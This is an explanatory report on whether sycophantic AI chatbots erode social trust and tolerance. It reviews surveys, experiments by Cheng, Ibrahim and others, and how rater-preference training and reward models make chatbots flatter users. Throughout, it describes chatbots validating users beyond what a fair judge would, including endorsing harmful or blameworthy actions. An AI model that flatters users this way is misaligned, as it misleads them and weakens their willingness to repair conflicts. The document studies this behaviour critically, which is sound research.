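# Whether AI chatbots can reduce social trust and tolerance of disagreement

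## The claim, and what trust, tolerance and polarisation mean

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The chatbots at the centre of the present debate, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to compose replies. People use chatbots for information, advice and sometimes company. In all these roles, chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or a fair judge would support. This is partly because developers train them to give answers that people like.

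Researchers and commentators disagree about whether the popularity of chatbots matters beyond individual conversations. According to the affirmation argument, people who keep hearing from chatbots that they are right will grow surer of themselves, less patient with disagreement and less trusting of others, and enough such people will make a society less trusting and less tolerant. According to the convergence argument, chatbots give people in every camp roughly the same well-sourced answers, and so draw them towards shared facts and moderate opinions.

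### How many people use chatbots, and for what

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, said the Gemini app had more than one billion monthly users, as Rijo reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Neither figure is a count of distinct people. A 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities counted logged-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), so someone with two accounts could be counted twice. The two totals also can't be added together, because many people use both products and one figure is weekly while the other is monthly.

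The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and published the results in June. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from about a third in 2024 (on a slightly different question), and that 24% use them daily. The most common purpose is searching for information, at 42% of all adults. A fifth get medical advice from chatbots, 13% get news, 10% get emotional support or advice, and 4% use them for companionship. *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, Pew's breakdown of the same survey by age, reports that 54% of adults under 30 use chatbots to search for information, compared with 20% of those aged 65 and over.

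The two arguments depend on different parts of these figures. The convergence argument is mostly about information and news, where the audience is already large. It is larger still if it includes the 60% of adults who read the AI-written summaries above search results, though those summaries are not conversations and offer little opportunity for flattery. The affirmation argument applies most naturally to personal advice, which fewer people seek from a chatbot, although a chatbot can just as well flatter someone who asks about immigration or a business plan.

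Users report little effect on their relationships. In the Pew survey, 6% of adults said chatbots help their relationships, 7% said chatbots hurt them, and 35% said neither. This is weak evidence either way, because nobody can observe how their friendships would have gone without the chatbot. People would find it particularly hard to notice a slow change in what they expect from others.

### The affirmation argument in five premises

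Writers who worry about sycophancy often move from a laboratory finding to a warning about society in a sentence or two. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Chatbots affirm their users more than other people do.
2. Affirmation makes users surer that they are right and less willing to yield.
3. Users come to prefer agreeable systems to people who disagree with them.
4. These effects last, and they extend beyond the matter discussed to people in general.
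5. The effects reach enough people to change society as a whole.

The conclusion is that trust and tolerance will fall across society.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) put thousands of requests for advice to eleven language models then in use and found that the models affirmed users' actions about 50% more than humans did. They studied what they call social sycophancy, which is affirmation of the user's actions, perspective and self-image. It can occur even when the chatbot contradicts what the user wrote. For example, if a user writes that they think they did something wrong and the chatbot replies that their actions make sense, the reply contradicts the user but still flatters them. The human answers in the comparison came from popular replies on the discussion site Reddit and from professional advice columnists.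 Strangers on Reddit are probably blunter than the friend or sister the user would otherwise have called, so the gap between a chatbot and a close friend could be much smaller than 50%.

Results so far are mixed on whether affirmation makes people more certain and less willing to give way. In experiments on conflicts between people, Cheng and colleagues found that participants who used a sycophantic chatbot judged themselves more in the right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) adds a theoretical model and an experiment in which information fitted to users' hypotheses raised their confidence without bringing them closer to the truth. By contrast, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues at Oxford, Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute,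 reports a longer experiment in which people discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. At the end, those with a sycophantic chatbot showed no less intellectual humility than those with a neutral one. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more.

The affirmation argument requires that people choose an agreeable chatbot over a *person* who disagrees with them, and the evidence for that preference is easy to overstate. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and asked which they would most like to continue with. A majority, 54.6%, picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance, but all three options were machines. In the three-week experiment, participants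 rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their chatbot and to friends or family. They were more inclined to go to friends and family, though the difference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which makes two claims, one about time and one about scope. The experiment lasted three weeks, which is long for a study of this kind but short compared with a habit that may last decades. As for scope, participants with the sycophantic chatbot ended the experiment slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on the seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed satisfaction beforehand as an exploratory measure, one included to look for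 a pattern, so another team should repeat the result before anyone relies heavily on it. Even if it holds, people can find their friends a little less satisfying without thinking any less of strangers. Some further process would have to turn disappointment with a husband or a colleague into a belief about people in general.

The effect on society also depends on how many people are affected. Suppose that sycophantic advice lowers social satisfaction by 0.2 points for everyone who uses chatbots for emotional support, and that these users are a tenth of adults. The national average would fall by 0.02 points, which no survey would detect. The effect could be larger if more people came to use chatbots this way, if the loss grew over years, or if users' changed behaviour also affected people who don't use chatbots.

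The argument needs every premise to be true, so doubts about each one add up. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all of them are true at about 17%. That is still a serious probability for a harm to an entire society. Even if a later premise is false, the first two would be enough to show that chatbots make quarrels harder to mend, whether or not they reduce trust across society.

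### The convergence argument

Kotran (2026) makes the rival case in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*. Many people now gather information through chatbots, after a decade in which they came to get much of it from social media feeds, which reward engagement rather than accuracy. Kotran argues that a chatbot answers the question put to it, and that its makers have a commercial reason to keep the answers accurate, because their most important customers are professionals, such as lawyers and bankers, who cannot use a system that makes things up. People who ask a chatbot instead of scrolling a feed should therefore get better information and see less from the polarising fringe. Kotran credits the journalists John Burn-Murdoch and Dylan Matthews and the philosopher Dan Williams, who all wrote on the subject earlier in 2026. Matthews calls language models an "epistemically converging"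 technology, meaning one that pushes people's pictures of reality closer together (quoted by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya in its account of Williams's essay). Williams expects people to move towards expert consensus and away from populist narratives. William Brady and Eli Finkel, who study polarisation, know this literature but reject its conclusion. Their newspaper commentary, *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, calls the argument "seductive" and says they would like it to be true.

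Both arguments could be right, because they concern different things. A chatbot might convince a woman that a rumour about vaccines is false and, the same evening, wrongly convince her that her brother owes her an apology. Her factual beliefs would then be closer to everyone else's, but her quarrel with her brother would be worse. Whether a society of people like her has become more divided depends on whether one measures factual disagreement or personal conflict.

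### Reading an experiment

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from randomised experiments, which assign people to different chatbots by chance. The groups differ at the start only by luck, so a large enough difference afterwards is evidence that the chatbot caused it. To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. The result is called a standardised effect, or d. In the three-week experiment, the satisfaction scores of 5.51 and 5.70 gave a d of 0.20. This means that a randomly chosen person from the neutral chatbot group would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference.

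A d measures the difference from a comparison group, and that group varies between studies. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants read either a reply that affirmed the person in the story or one that sided with the human consensus that this person was in the wrong. Part of the difference between those groups may come from the contradiction rather than the flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues compared their sycophantic chatbot mainly with a neutral one that laid out several perspectives without taking sides, and they also included a challenging chatbot and a group without any chatbot. That design isolates affirmation better, which may be one reason some of their effects are smaller or absent. To study the effect on society, the ideal comparison would be with what people would have done otherwise, which might be asking a friend (who also flatters), scrolling through social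 media, or brooding alone.

### Trust, and its several objects

Generalised trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. For over 50 years, interviewers have measured it with a single question: generally speaking, can most people be trusted, or does one need to be very careful in dealing with people? Nearly every headline about declining trust is based on the share of people who choose the trusting answer.

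This question is a crude measure of trust. Its two answers are not opposites, since a person may think most people are honest and still be careful. People also interpret "most people" differently. Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel compared 51 countries in 2011 and found that respondents in some, including China, had a much narrower circle in mind, so a high national score partly reflected trust in familiar people. Small changes are also hard to detect with only two possible answers. If 35% of people give the trusting answer, an experimenter would need roughly 9,000 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 33%. The chatbot experiments described above had between a few hundred and some 1,400 participants in total. Some surveys use a scale from 0 to 10 instead, which helps.

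Economists prefer to measure trust by watching what people do with money. In the trust game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995, a sender receives ten dollars and may pass any part of it to an anonymous stranger. The experimenters triple that amount, and the stranger decides how much to give back. A sender who cares only about money and expects nothing back should send nothing, but senders in the original experiment passed on $5.16 on average. The amount sent is the usual measure of trust, and the share returned is the usual measure of trustworthiness. Both measures can also reflect other motives. A sender, for example, may be generous or enjoy gambling without being trusting. The game and the survey question also don't agree well. When Edward Glaeser and colleagues gave both to the same Harvard students in 2000, the survey answers were better at predicting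 how much students returned than how much they sent. Researchers who report that a chatbot changed "trust" should therefore specify which of these they measured.

Three other kinds of trust are easy to mistake for the generalised kind.

Particularised trust is trust in people one knows or sees as part of one's own group. It can be strong where generalised trust is weak, as in a village where families rely on their relatives and suspect outsiders. The experiments on sycophancy have so far mostly measured things closer to particularised trust than to beliefs about strangers, such as people's satisfaction with their social lives or how much effort they expect it will take to be understood by a friend.

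Trust in institutions means trust in bodies such as courts, parliaments, newspapers and companies. In the Pew survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop it responsibly. Someone can hold both opinions and still trust a stranger enough to lend them a phone.

Trust in AI is different from trust in people, and the two can move in opposite directions. Cheng and colleagues found that participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more than the one that did not flatter them. This matters for how much people will rely on such systems, but it does not show that they trust other people less, because trust in a chatbot can rise without trust in people falling.

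### Tolerance, and readiness to listen

Political tolerance is willingness to grant rights and a hearing to people whose views one dislikes, so a person who has no objection to socialists shows no tolerance by letting them hold a rally. This made early surveys of tolerance hard to interpret. In the 1950s Samuel Stouffer asked Americans whether communists, socialists and atheists should be free to give speeches or teach. Later surveys found more people saying yes, but part of the increase may have been because fewer people disliked socialists and atheists, not because people had become more tolerant.

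In 1979, John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus proposed the least-liked-group method as a way to measure tolerance. The interviewer asks each respondent to name the group they like least, either from a list that runs from the far left to the far right or from outside it. Everyone then answers the same questions about the group they named, such as whether its members should be free to make a speech in the city, hold public rallies or teach in public schools, and whether the government should outlaw the group or tap its telephones. A communist who would ban fascists therefore gets the same score as a fascist who would ban communists. Because the questions cover only one group, the method can't distinguish someone who would silence just that group from someone who would silence ten. It also counts respondents as intolerant if they would ban rallies by a group that plans violence, which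 many convinced liberals would do.

Willingness to engage is readiness to listen to or talk with someone who disagrees. A tolerant person may lack it, defending an opponent's right to speak but refusing to listen. Researchers measure it in two main ways. One is to ask people to describe themselves. The receptiveness scale, which Julia Minson, Frances Chen and Catherine Tinsley published in 2020, does this with 18 statements that cover curiosity about opposing views, anger at them, contempt for the people who hold them, and topics that a person considers closed to debate. The other is to offer people a choice and see what they do. Jeremy Frimer, Linda Skitka and Matt Motyl did this in 2017 and found that most participants, both liberal and conservative, gave up a chance of extra money to avoid reading the other side's opinions. A choice is harder to fake than a self-description, but it can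 still be misread, because people sometimes read opposing views only to find arguments against them.

Of all the outcomes, willingness to engage is the one sycophantic chatbots might most plausibly change. A flattering answer could lead fairly directly to a refusal to hear one's critics, but it would take several more steps to lead to a vote to ban somebody's rally.

### Polarisation of feeling and of opinion

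Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing political side, however far apart the two sides' policies are. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and often report the gap between a person's ratings of the two sides. An American Democrat who gives Democrats 75 and Republicans 25 has a gap of 50 points. The gap grows to 60 if this person warms to Democrats by ten points and feels the same about Republicans, so it helps to look at the rating of the opposing side alone. Ratings also depend on whom people have in mind. James Druckman and Matthew Levendusky showed in 2019 that people who rate "the other party" tend to think of its politicians, whom they feel colder towards than its ordinary voters.

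Attitude extremity is the distance between a person's view on an issue and the midpoint of the scale. It describes opinions rather than feelings. On a scale from 1 to 7 the midpoint is 4, so answers of 2 and 6 are equally extreme. Moving from 3 to 5 therefore changes a person's side but not their extremity, while moving from 5 to 7 makes them more extreme. Extremity also differs from certainty, since someone can be sure that the moderate position is correct.

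Extremity also differs from division. If three people answer 2, 4 and 6 on a scale with a midpoint of 4, they disagree, and their average extremity is 1.33. If all three then move to 6, their average extremity rises to 2, but they now agree. An experiment that finds more extreme opinions among users of sycophantic chatbots is therefore evidence about division only if we also know which direction each user moved. A chatbot that pushes people further in the direction they already lean would divide them, while one that pushes everyone in the same direction would unite them, possibly around something false.

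These outcomes do not always change together, even within one experiment. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 469 Americans argue about politics with a chatbot and 58 others write essays. Affective polarisation fell among people who defended their own opinion while the chatbot argued the other side, meaning that their feelings about those who agreed and those who disagreed with them became more similar. But compared with people who wrote an essay defending their own view, they lost some support for democratic norms (d = 0.35), and their political intolerance changed no more than the essay writers' did. The estimates are rough because there were so few essay writers, but they are a reason not to treat greater warmth towards opponents as greater tolerance of them.

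### Hard cases

After months of talking to a chatbot, a woman might move from 5 to 7 on the question of banning private cars from city centres, yet still go every week to a residents' meeting full of motorists, hear them out and defend their right to demonstrate. Her attitude extremity has risen, but her tolerance and willingness to engage have not fallen, so by the definitions above she is not evidence for the affirmation argument's conclusion. Her neighbour, who answers 4 to every question and walks out of any conversation about politics, looks moderate on the opinion scale but is less willing to engage. So a finding that sycophantic chatbots make opinions more extreme, if it holds up, would not show whether users also stop listening.

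The reverse can happen to a whole society. Suppose that chatbots do what Williams expects, and that within ten years 95 people in 100 accept the expert view on some question where 60 accepted it before. Suppose also that the 95 have come to see the other five as cranks who don't deserve a hearing, and would happily keep them out of classrooms and off the air. Thermometer ratings between the two big parties might even improve, since both now look down on the same small group. Opinion would have converged, as the convergence argument predicts, but tolerance would be lower than before. This is plausible because people have more reason to tolerate dissenters who are numerous enough to hit back at the next election. Convergence would also make expert error more harmful, because the few people who knew the experts were wrong would be the ones nobody else listened to.

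Falling trust is likewise not always harmful. If telephone fraud doubles, people who become warier of unknown callers have learned something true. The trust game shows how one might tell a mistake from a correct judgement. In the 1995 experiment, senders passed on an average of $5.16 and got back $4.66, a small loss. A player who kept the whole ten dollars might have been ungenerous, but would not have been wrong about other people. A fall in trust would count as harm if it left people less trusting than others' conduct warrants. To detect that, a researcher has to measure the conduct as well as the belief.

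Advice can also be right to lower trust. If a user says their partner reads their messages and controls their money, a chatbot that confirms the user's suspicion is right to lower their trust in that partner. Its answer is sycophantic only if a fair judge who had heard both sides would have answered differently, and the chatbot has heard only the user's side.

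## How AI affirmation changes conflicts between people

When someone describes a quarrel to a chatbot, the chatbot gets one side of the story and often takes that side. Most of the evidence for the first two premises of the affirmation argument comes from conversations like this, so it concerns social sycophancy. This is harder to check than agreement with a false factual claim, which anyone can look up. If a chatbot assures a user that they were right to leave their brother off a guest list, only someone who knew both sides could say whether the user deserved the approval.

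### Why chatbots affirm their users

Chatbots affirm users largely because of how developers train them. A language model first learns to continue text, and developers then teach it which replies people prefer. They show raters two replies to the same message and record which one each rater picks. They use many such choices to build a second program, called a reward model, which predicts how much a rater would like a reply. They then adjust the chatbot until its replies score highly. If raters even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, agreement raises the score, and the chatbot learns to agree even in conversations that no rater saw.

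Feedback from ordinary users can also make a chatbot more sycophantic. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after users complained that it flattered them constantly. The company later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's combined changes had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

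How much raters favour agreeable chatbot replies depends on who they are and what they are asked to do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three large datasets in which people compared replies. For each, it calculated the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points among paid crowdworkers, 8.6 among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between two replies, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a project that recruited raters in five countries to study their values. Ties were the most common result in all three.

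The collections differed most when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, which is where flattery does most harm. In those cases, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The common explanation that people reward flattery and chatbots learn it is therefore only partly right, because what chatbots learn also depends on how developers collect the ratings.

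Developers also use AI systems to grade replies, which is another way models can become sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with grading rules that stressed qualities like supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the rules played those qualities down. The researchers had picked the qualities because they seemed likely to have this effect, so the experiment shows that grading rules can increase sycophancy, but not how much they do so in commercial training.

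Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to train sycophancy out of chatbots, because flattered users come back. In their experiments, participants who got a sycophantic reply rated themselves about 13% more likely to use the same adviser again. But they were being compared with participants whose adviser told them they were in the wrong.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) made a comparison closer to the choice a company faces. Its 1,510 participants discussed economic decisions with either an ordinary chatbot, which was already sycophantic, or one instructed to be more so. Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The two results are consistent if people prefer flattery to reproach but don't want more flattery than they already get. In that case, commercial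 pressure would keep sycophancy roughly where it is. A public embarrassment like the one over GPT-4o pushes companies to reduce it, though users probably complained only because the flattery was so extreme.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues published the final version of their study in *Science* in March 2026. They tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, on three sets of messages:

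- 3,027 general requests for personal advice, each with a human answer for comparison.
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. In every post used, the community had decided that they were.
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

They then measured how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. Overall, the models did so 49% more often than humans did. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed the user in 47% of the cases involving harmful actions. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. Humans judged that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

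The 49% figure is easy to misread. For general requests for advice, which had a real human rate for comparison, tables in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues show that human advisers endorsed the user in 39% of cases and the models in about 87%. The models endorsed users more than twice as often, a gap of about 48 percentage points.

Both rates exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly criticised the user, which made up more than half of the replies from every model and from the humans. When all replies are counted, chatbots differ from human advisers mainly in how rarely they tell people they were wrong. The humans explicitly disapproved in 19% of their replies, GPT-4o in under 2%, and no model in more than about 7%. The difference in explicit endorsement was modest, at about 19% for GPT-4o and 12% for the humans.

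The Reddit result doesn't establish whether the models were biased towards the user or simply judged badly. The researchers chose only posts where the community blamed the poster, so the human rate of endorsement was zero by design. A model choosing verdicts at random would have cleared half the posters, close to the 51% observed. Telling bias from bad judgement would also require knowing how often the models blamed posters whom the community had cleared. The general requests for advice are better evidence of bias, because the models and the humans answered the same unselected questions.

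### What happened to people in a conflict

The same paper reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a written dilemma.

In one of the four dilemmas, a man and his wife, who is six weeks pregnant, are at his brother's house for Christmas. The brother's wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. The man quietly tells his parents about the pregnancy. When his siblings notice that his wife isn't drinking, he tells them too and asks them to keep it to themselves. The brother tells his own wife, who cries for the rest of the holiday. The man asks whether he was in the wrong.

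The sycophantic reply told the man that he was not in the wrong. It said that sharing joyful news is natural, that he had tried to be considerate, and that he should not feel guilty. The other reply told him that he was in the wrong, because six weeks is early to announce a pregnancy, he had done it in the home of a woman who had just lost one, and he could have told his parents privately at another time. It added that such insensitivity was probably why his sister-in-law did not feel close to his family. The story does not support that remark, since the man had written only that she wasn't close to her own family. Participants in the comparison group therefore received a partly unfair reprimand, not just a reply without flattery.

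After reading one of the replies, participants wrote a message to the other person in the story. They then rated how right they had been and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The table shows the difference between the sycophantic and disapproving conditions in points on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

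| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written dilemma, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Written dilemma, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

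The effects are clear in all three studies, but they shrink as the situation becomes more real. Someone reading about an invented Christmas conflict has little to go on except the AI's reply and may repeat its verdict, while someone discussing their own quarrel remembers what happened and already has feelings about it. Willingness to repair the relationship fell by about 10% in the live study, which is the better guide to ordinary life.

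Participants' messages to the other person give some evidence beyond the rating scales. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault in their messages after a disapproving AI reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic reply that told them they were blameless. This analysis was exploratory, and the instructions asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so some may have just repeated the verdict they had read.

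Participants also rated the replies of the adviser that flattered them 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat and the experiment on tone, they trusted its competence 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more.

### The missing point of view

In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues studied, the sycophantic chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, and the disapproving chatbot did so much more often. Perhaps affirmation has these effects because people who hear mostly about their own feelings and reasons stop thinking about the person they hurt, and so see less to apologise for.

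This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The two chatbots differed both in their verdicts and in how often they mentioned the other person, and either difference could have changed participants' minds. A proper test would include a chatbot that takes the user's side but also explains the other person's perspective. A later result from the study of 1,099 people by Ibrahim and colleagues counts against the explanation, because talking to a sycophantic chatbot did not reduce perspective-taking compared with talking to a neutral one.

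### Why a label or a cooler tone did not help

In the first experiment, half the participants read a reply that sounded like a close friend, starting with "Hey there", and half read a plainer version with the same content. Tone made no detectable difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Those who believed it came from a person trusted the source more and rated the advice more highly, but the sycophantic reply had about the same effect on both groups.

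*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a test in which 2,800 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real dispute. Some saw no banner above the chat. Others saw a notice that the chatbot was an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or that warning with a description of the harm sycophancy can do. The warnings changed what participants thought of the chatbot, but not how right they felt or how ready they were to make amends.

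People who know that an adviser is biased still don't know what an unbiased adviser would have said. Someone who learns that a chatbot flatters its users still has only the chatbot's reasons to consider, and those may be good. Flattery can also be hard to spot when it sounds like analysis. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship. In the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy had more effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective.

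### The comparison with a disapproving chatbot

The most serious weakness of the experiments is that they had no neutral condition. In the live study, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The results imply that participants' average rating of how right they were was about 5.2 after the first chatbot and 4.2 after the second. The average without a conversation is unknown. If people already rate themselves at 5.2 in their own quarrels, which is easy to believe, then the sycophantic chatbot had no effect and the disapproving one made people humbler. Conlon and Schwardmann also object that the design cannot show how using AI compares with deciding alone. In their own experiment on economic decisions, which included a group without a chatbot, even the more sycophantic version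 did not push people further towards what they were already inclined to do.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacked a neutral comparison, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Ibrahim and colleagues did make this comparison, and found that participants blamed the other person no more after a sycophantic conversation than after a neutral one. This could mean that affirmation is fairly harmless in a quarrel, or that both chatbots in effect affirmed the user. The first explanation seems somewhat more likely, because their checks, including participants' own perceptions, confirmed that the chatbots behaved differently. But blaming someone else is a different outcome from feeling in the right, and a study that used a neutral comparison and measured willingness to apologise would be more useful than either of these.

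Given the same conversations, GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users about as often as the sycophantic chatbot did. The experiments therefore support the narrower conclusion that people who take a quarrel to an ordinary chatbot of that generation probably come away more certain that they are right than if they had talked to someone who thought they were wrong. How much harm this does depends on how often they would otherwise have had someone like that to talk to.

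It also depends on whether the user was wrong. In the written dilemmas, the Reddit community had decided that the user was. In the live study, nobody had judged who was wrong, and the researchers asked for low-stakes conflicts in which either side might have a point. Some of those participants may have been owed an apology rather than owing one, and for them, feeling less need to apologise could be an improvement.

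The study also has more ordinary limits. All the participants lived in the United States and spoke English, and what counts as a proper apology varies between cultures. They answered straight after one session. The study recorded what they said they should do, but many people who intend to apologise never do, and others apologise after insisting they won't.

### Responses from other researchers

Published criticism has focused on the human responses used as a baseline. In a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University wrote that the experiments established a causal link between how developers train models and how people then behave, but that questions about method remained. Meng doubted that highly rated online comments or expert answers capture how people deal with each other in everyday life, where they also flatter. Meng added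 that reducing sycophancy might make chatbots seem less empathetic and so less attractive to use. The letter appeared with a reply, and Simanaitis (2026) quotes both in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues replied that the right baseline depends on the chatbot's role, and that users expect the same system to be an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had used judgements by third parties with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because many users see AI as objective. They had repeated the comparison with paid crowdworkers instead of Reddit users and got similar results. They conceded they did not know whether friends and relatives would differ from chatbots more or less than strangers do.

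That reply is a good answer to the worry that Reddit users are unusual, but it doesn't help much with the affirmation argument, which is about chatbots replacing the people users would otherwise have consulted. If most of those people are friends who would also have said "you did nothing wrong", the change is small.

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in the same issue of *Science* as the study. In the Scientific American article *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Perry said that criticism from other people is unpleasant but teaches us how to behave, and that people who get less of it will be worse at dealing with others. This claim is about years of use, so one conversation can't confirm it. In the same article, Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact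 of AI at Pennsylvania State University, called the study's result "a bit of a floor" for how sycophantic models can be, because small changes in the wording of a question can flip their moral judgements. Calacci also said that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people use a model. Even if it does, the effect on users may not grow, since they might get used to flattery and start to ignore it.

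### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models between March and August 2025, and companies have since replaced most of them. The newer models are much less sycophantic about factual claims. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports zero factual sycophancy in 22 of 24 measurements, on models including GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, with a standard prompt, validated the user in 80% of requests for personal advice, compared with 30% for human advisers. The sample had only ten requests, so the percentages are very rough, but they suggest that eliminating sycophancy about facts does not eliminate it in personal advice.

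*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that sycophancy has fallen. It analysed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which users asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users argued back and 9% of the rest. Anthropic then built training examples around the ways users press for agreement, and reported that its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6.

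That improvement may be smaller than it appears. Another Claude model did the grading, and Anthropic notes that it can't say how much of the change came from the new training. The test also used conversations in which earlier models had failed, and some of those failures were presumably due to chance and would not have recurred on a second attempt. Later results also suggest improvement, however. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's audits gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for its predecessor, Opus 5.

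The industry as a whole looks different. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model offered more arguments for the user's inclination than against it, and the imbalance showed no significant trend from 2024 to September 2026. The messages concerned matters like savings and lotteries, so the results don't rule out progress on personal quarrels, but they make it unlikely that developers have solved the general problem.

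One complication for all these numbers is that most researchers query models through the programming interface for software developers, while the public uses an app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the two for four current models and found that the results differed.

Tests of social sycophancy also partly measure politeness. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers reworded human comments from the Reddit forum to sound more open to the poster's view while keeping their conclusions. The reworded comments scored as more sycophantic, even though they blamed the same people. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) likewise found that measured sycophancy overlaps with empathy. Training a chatbot only to lower these scores might make it ruder without making it more honest.

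On balance, sycophancy about facts has fallen a great deal on the standard tests. Sycophancy about people's conduct has probably fallen in Claude, but there is no good evidence yet that it has fallen across chatbots generally.

### Trust in people outside the conflict

In all three experiments, Cheng and colleagues asked participants about their trust only in the adviser. Participants also judged their own conduct and what they owed the other person. The researchers did not ask whether participants still trusted that person, thought less of their other friends, or believed that most people can be trusted.

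These answers need not go together. The man from the Christmas story might decide that he owes his sister-in-law nothing and still leave his front door unlocked. Or he might fall out with his brother's family, find the next few Christmases lonely, and come to expect less of people in general, but that would take years and depend on much besides the chatbot. An experiment could begin to test this by asking participants about relatives, colleagues and strangers some months after the conversations, and by including one group that used a neutral chatbot and another that used none.

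## How AI affirmation changes political certainty

A chatbot can draw on far more published facts and arguments about gun control or immigration than about a user's family quarrel, and it can affirm the user's political opinion by presenting the ones that support it. This could make people more certain of that opinion even if the chatbot never compliments them or says anything false.

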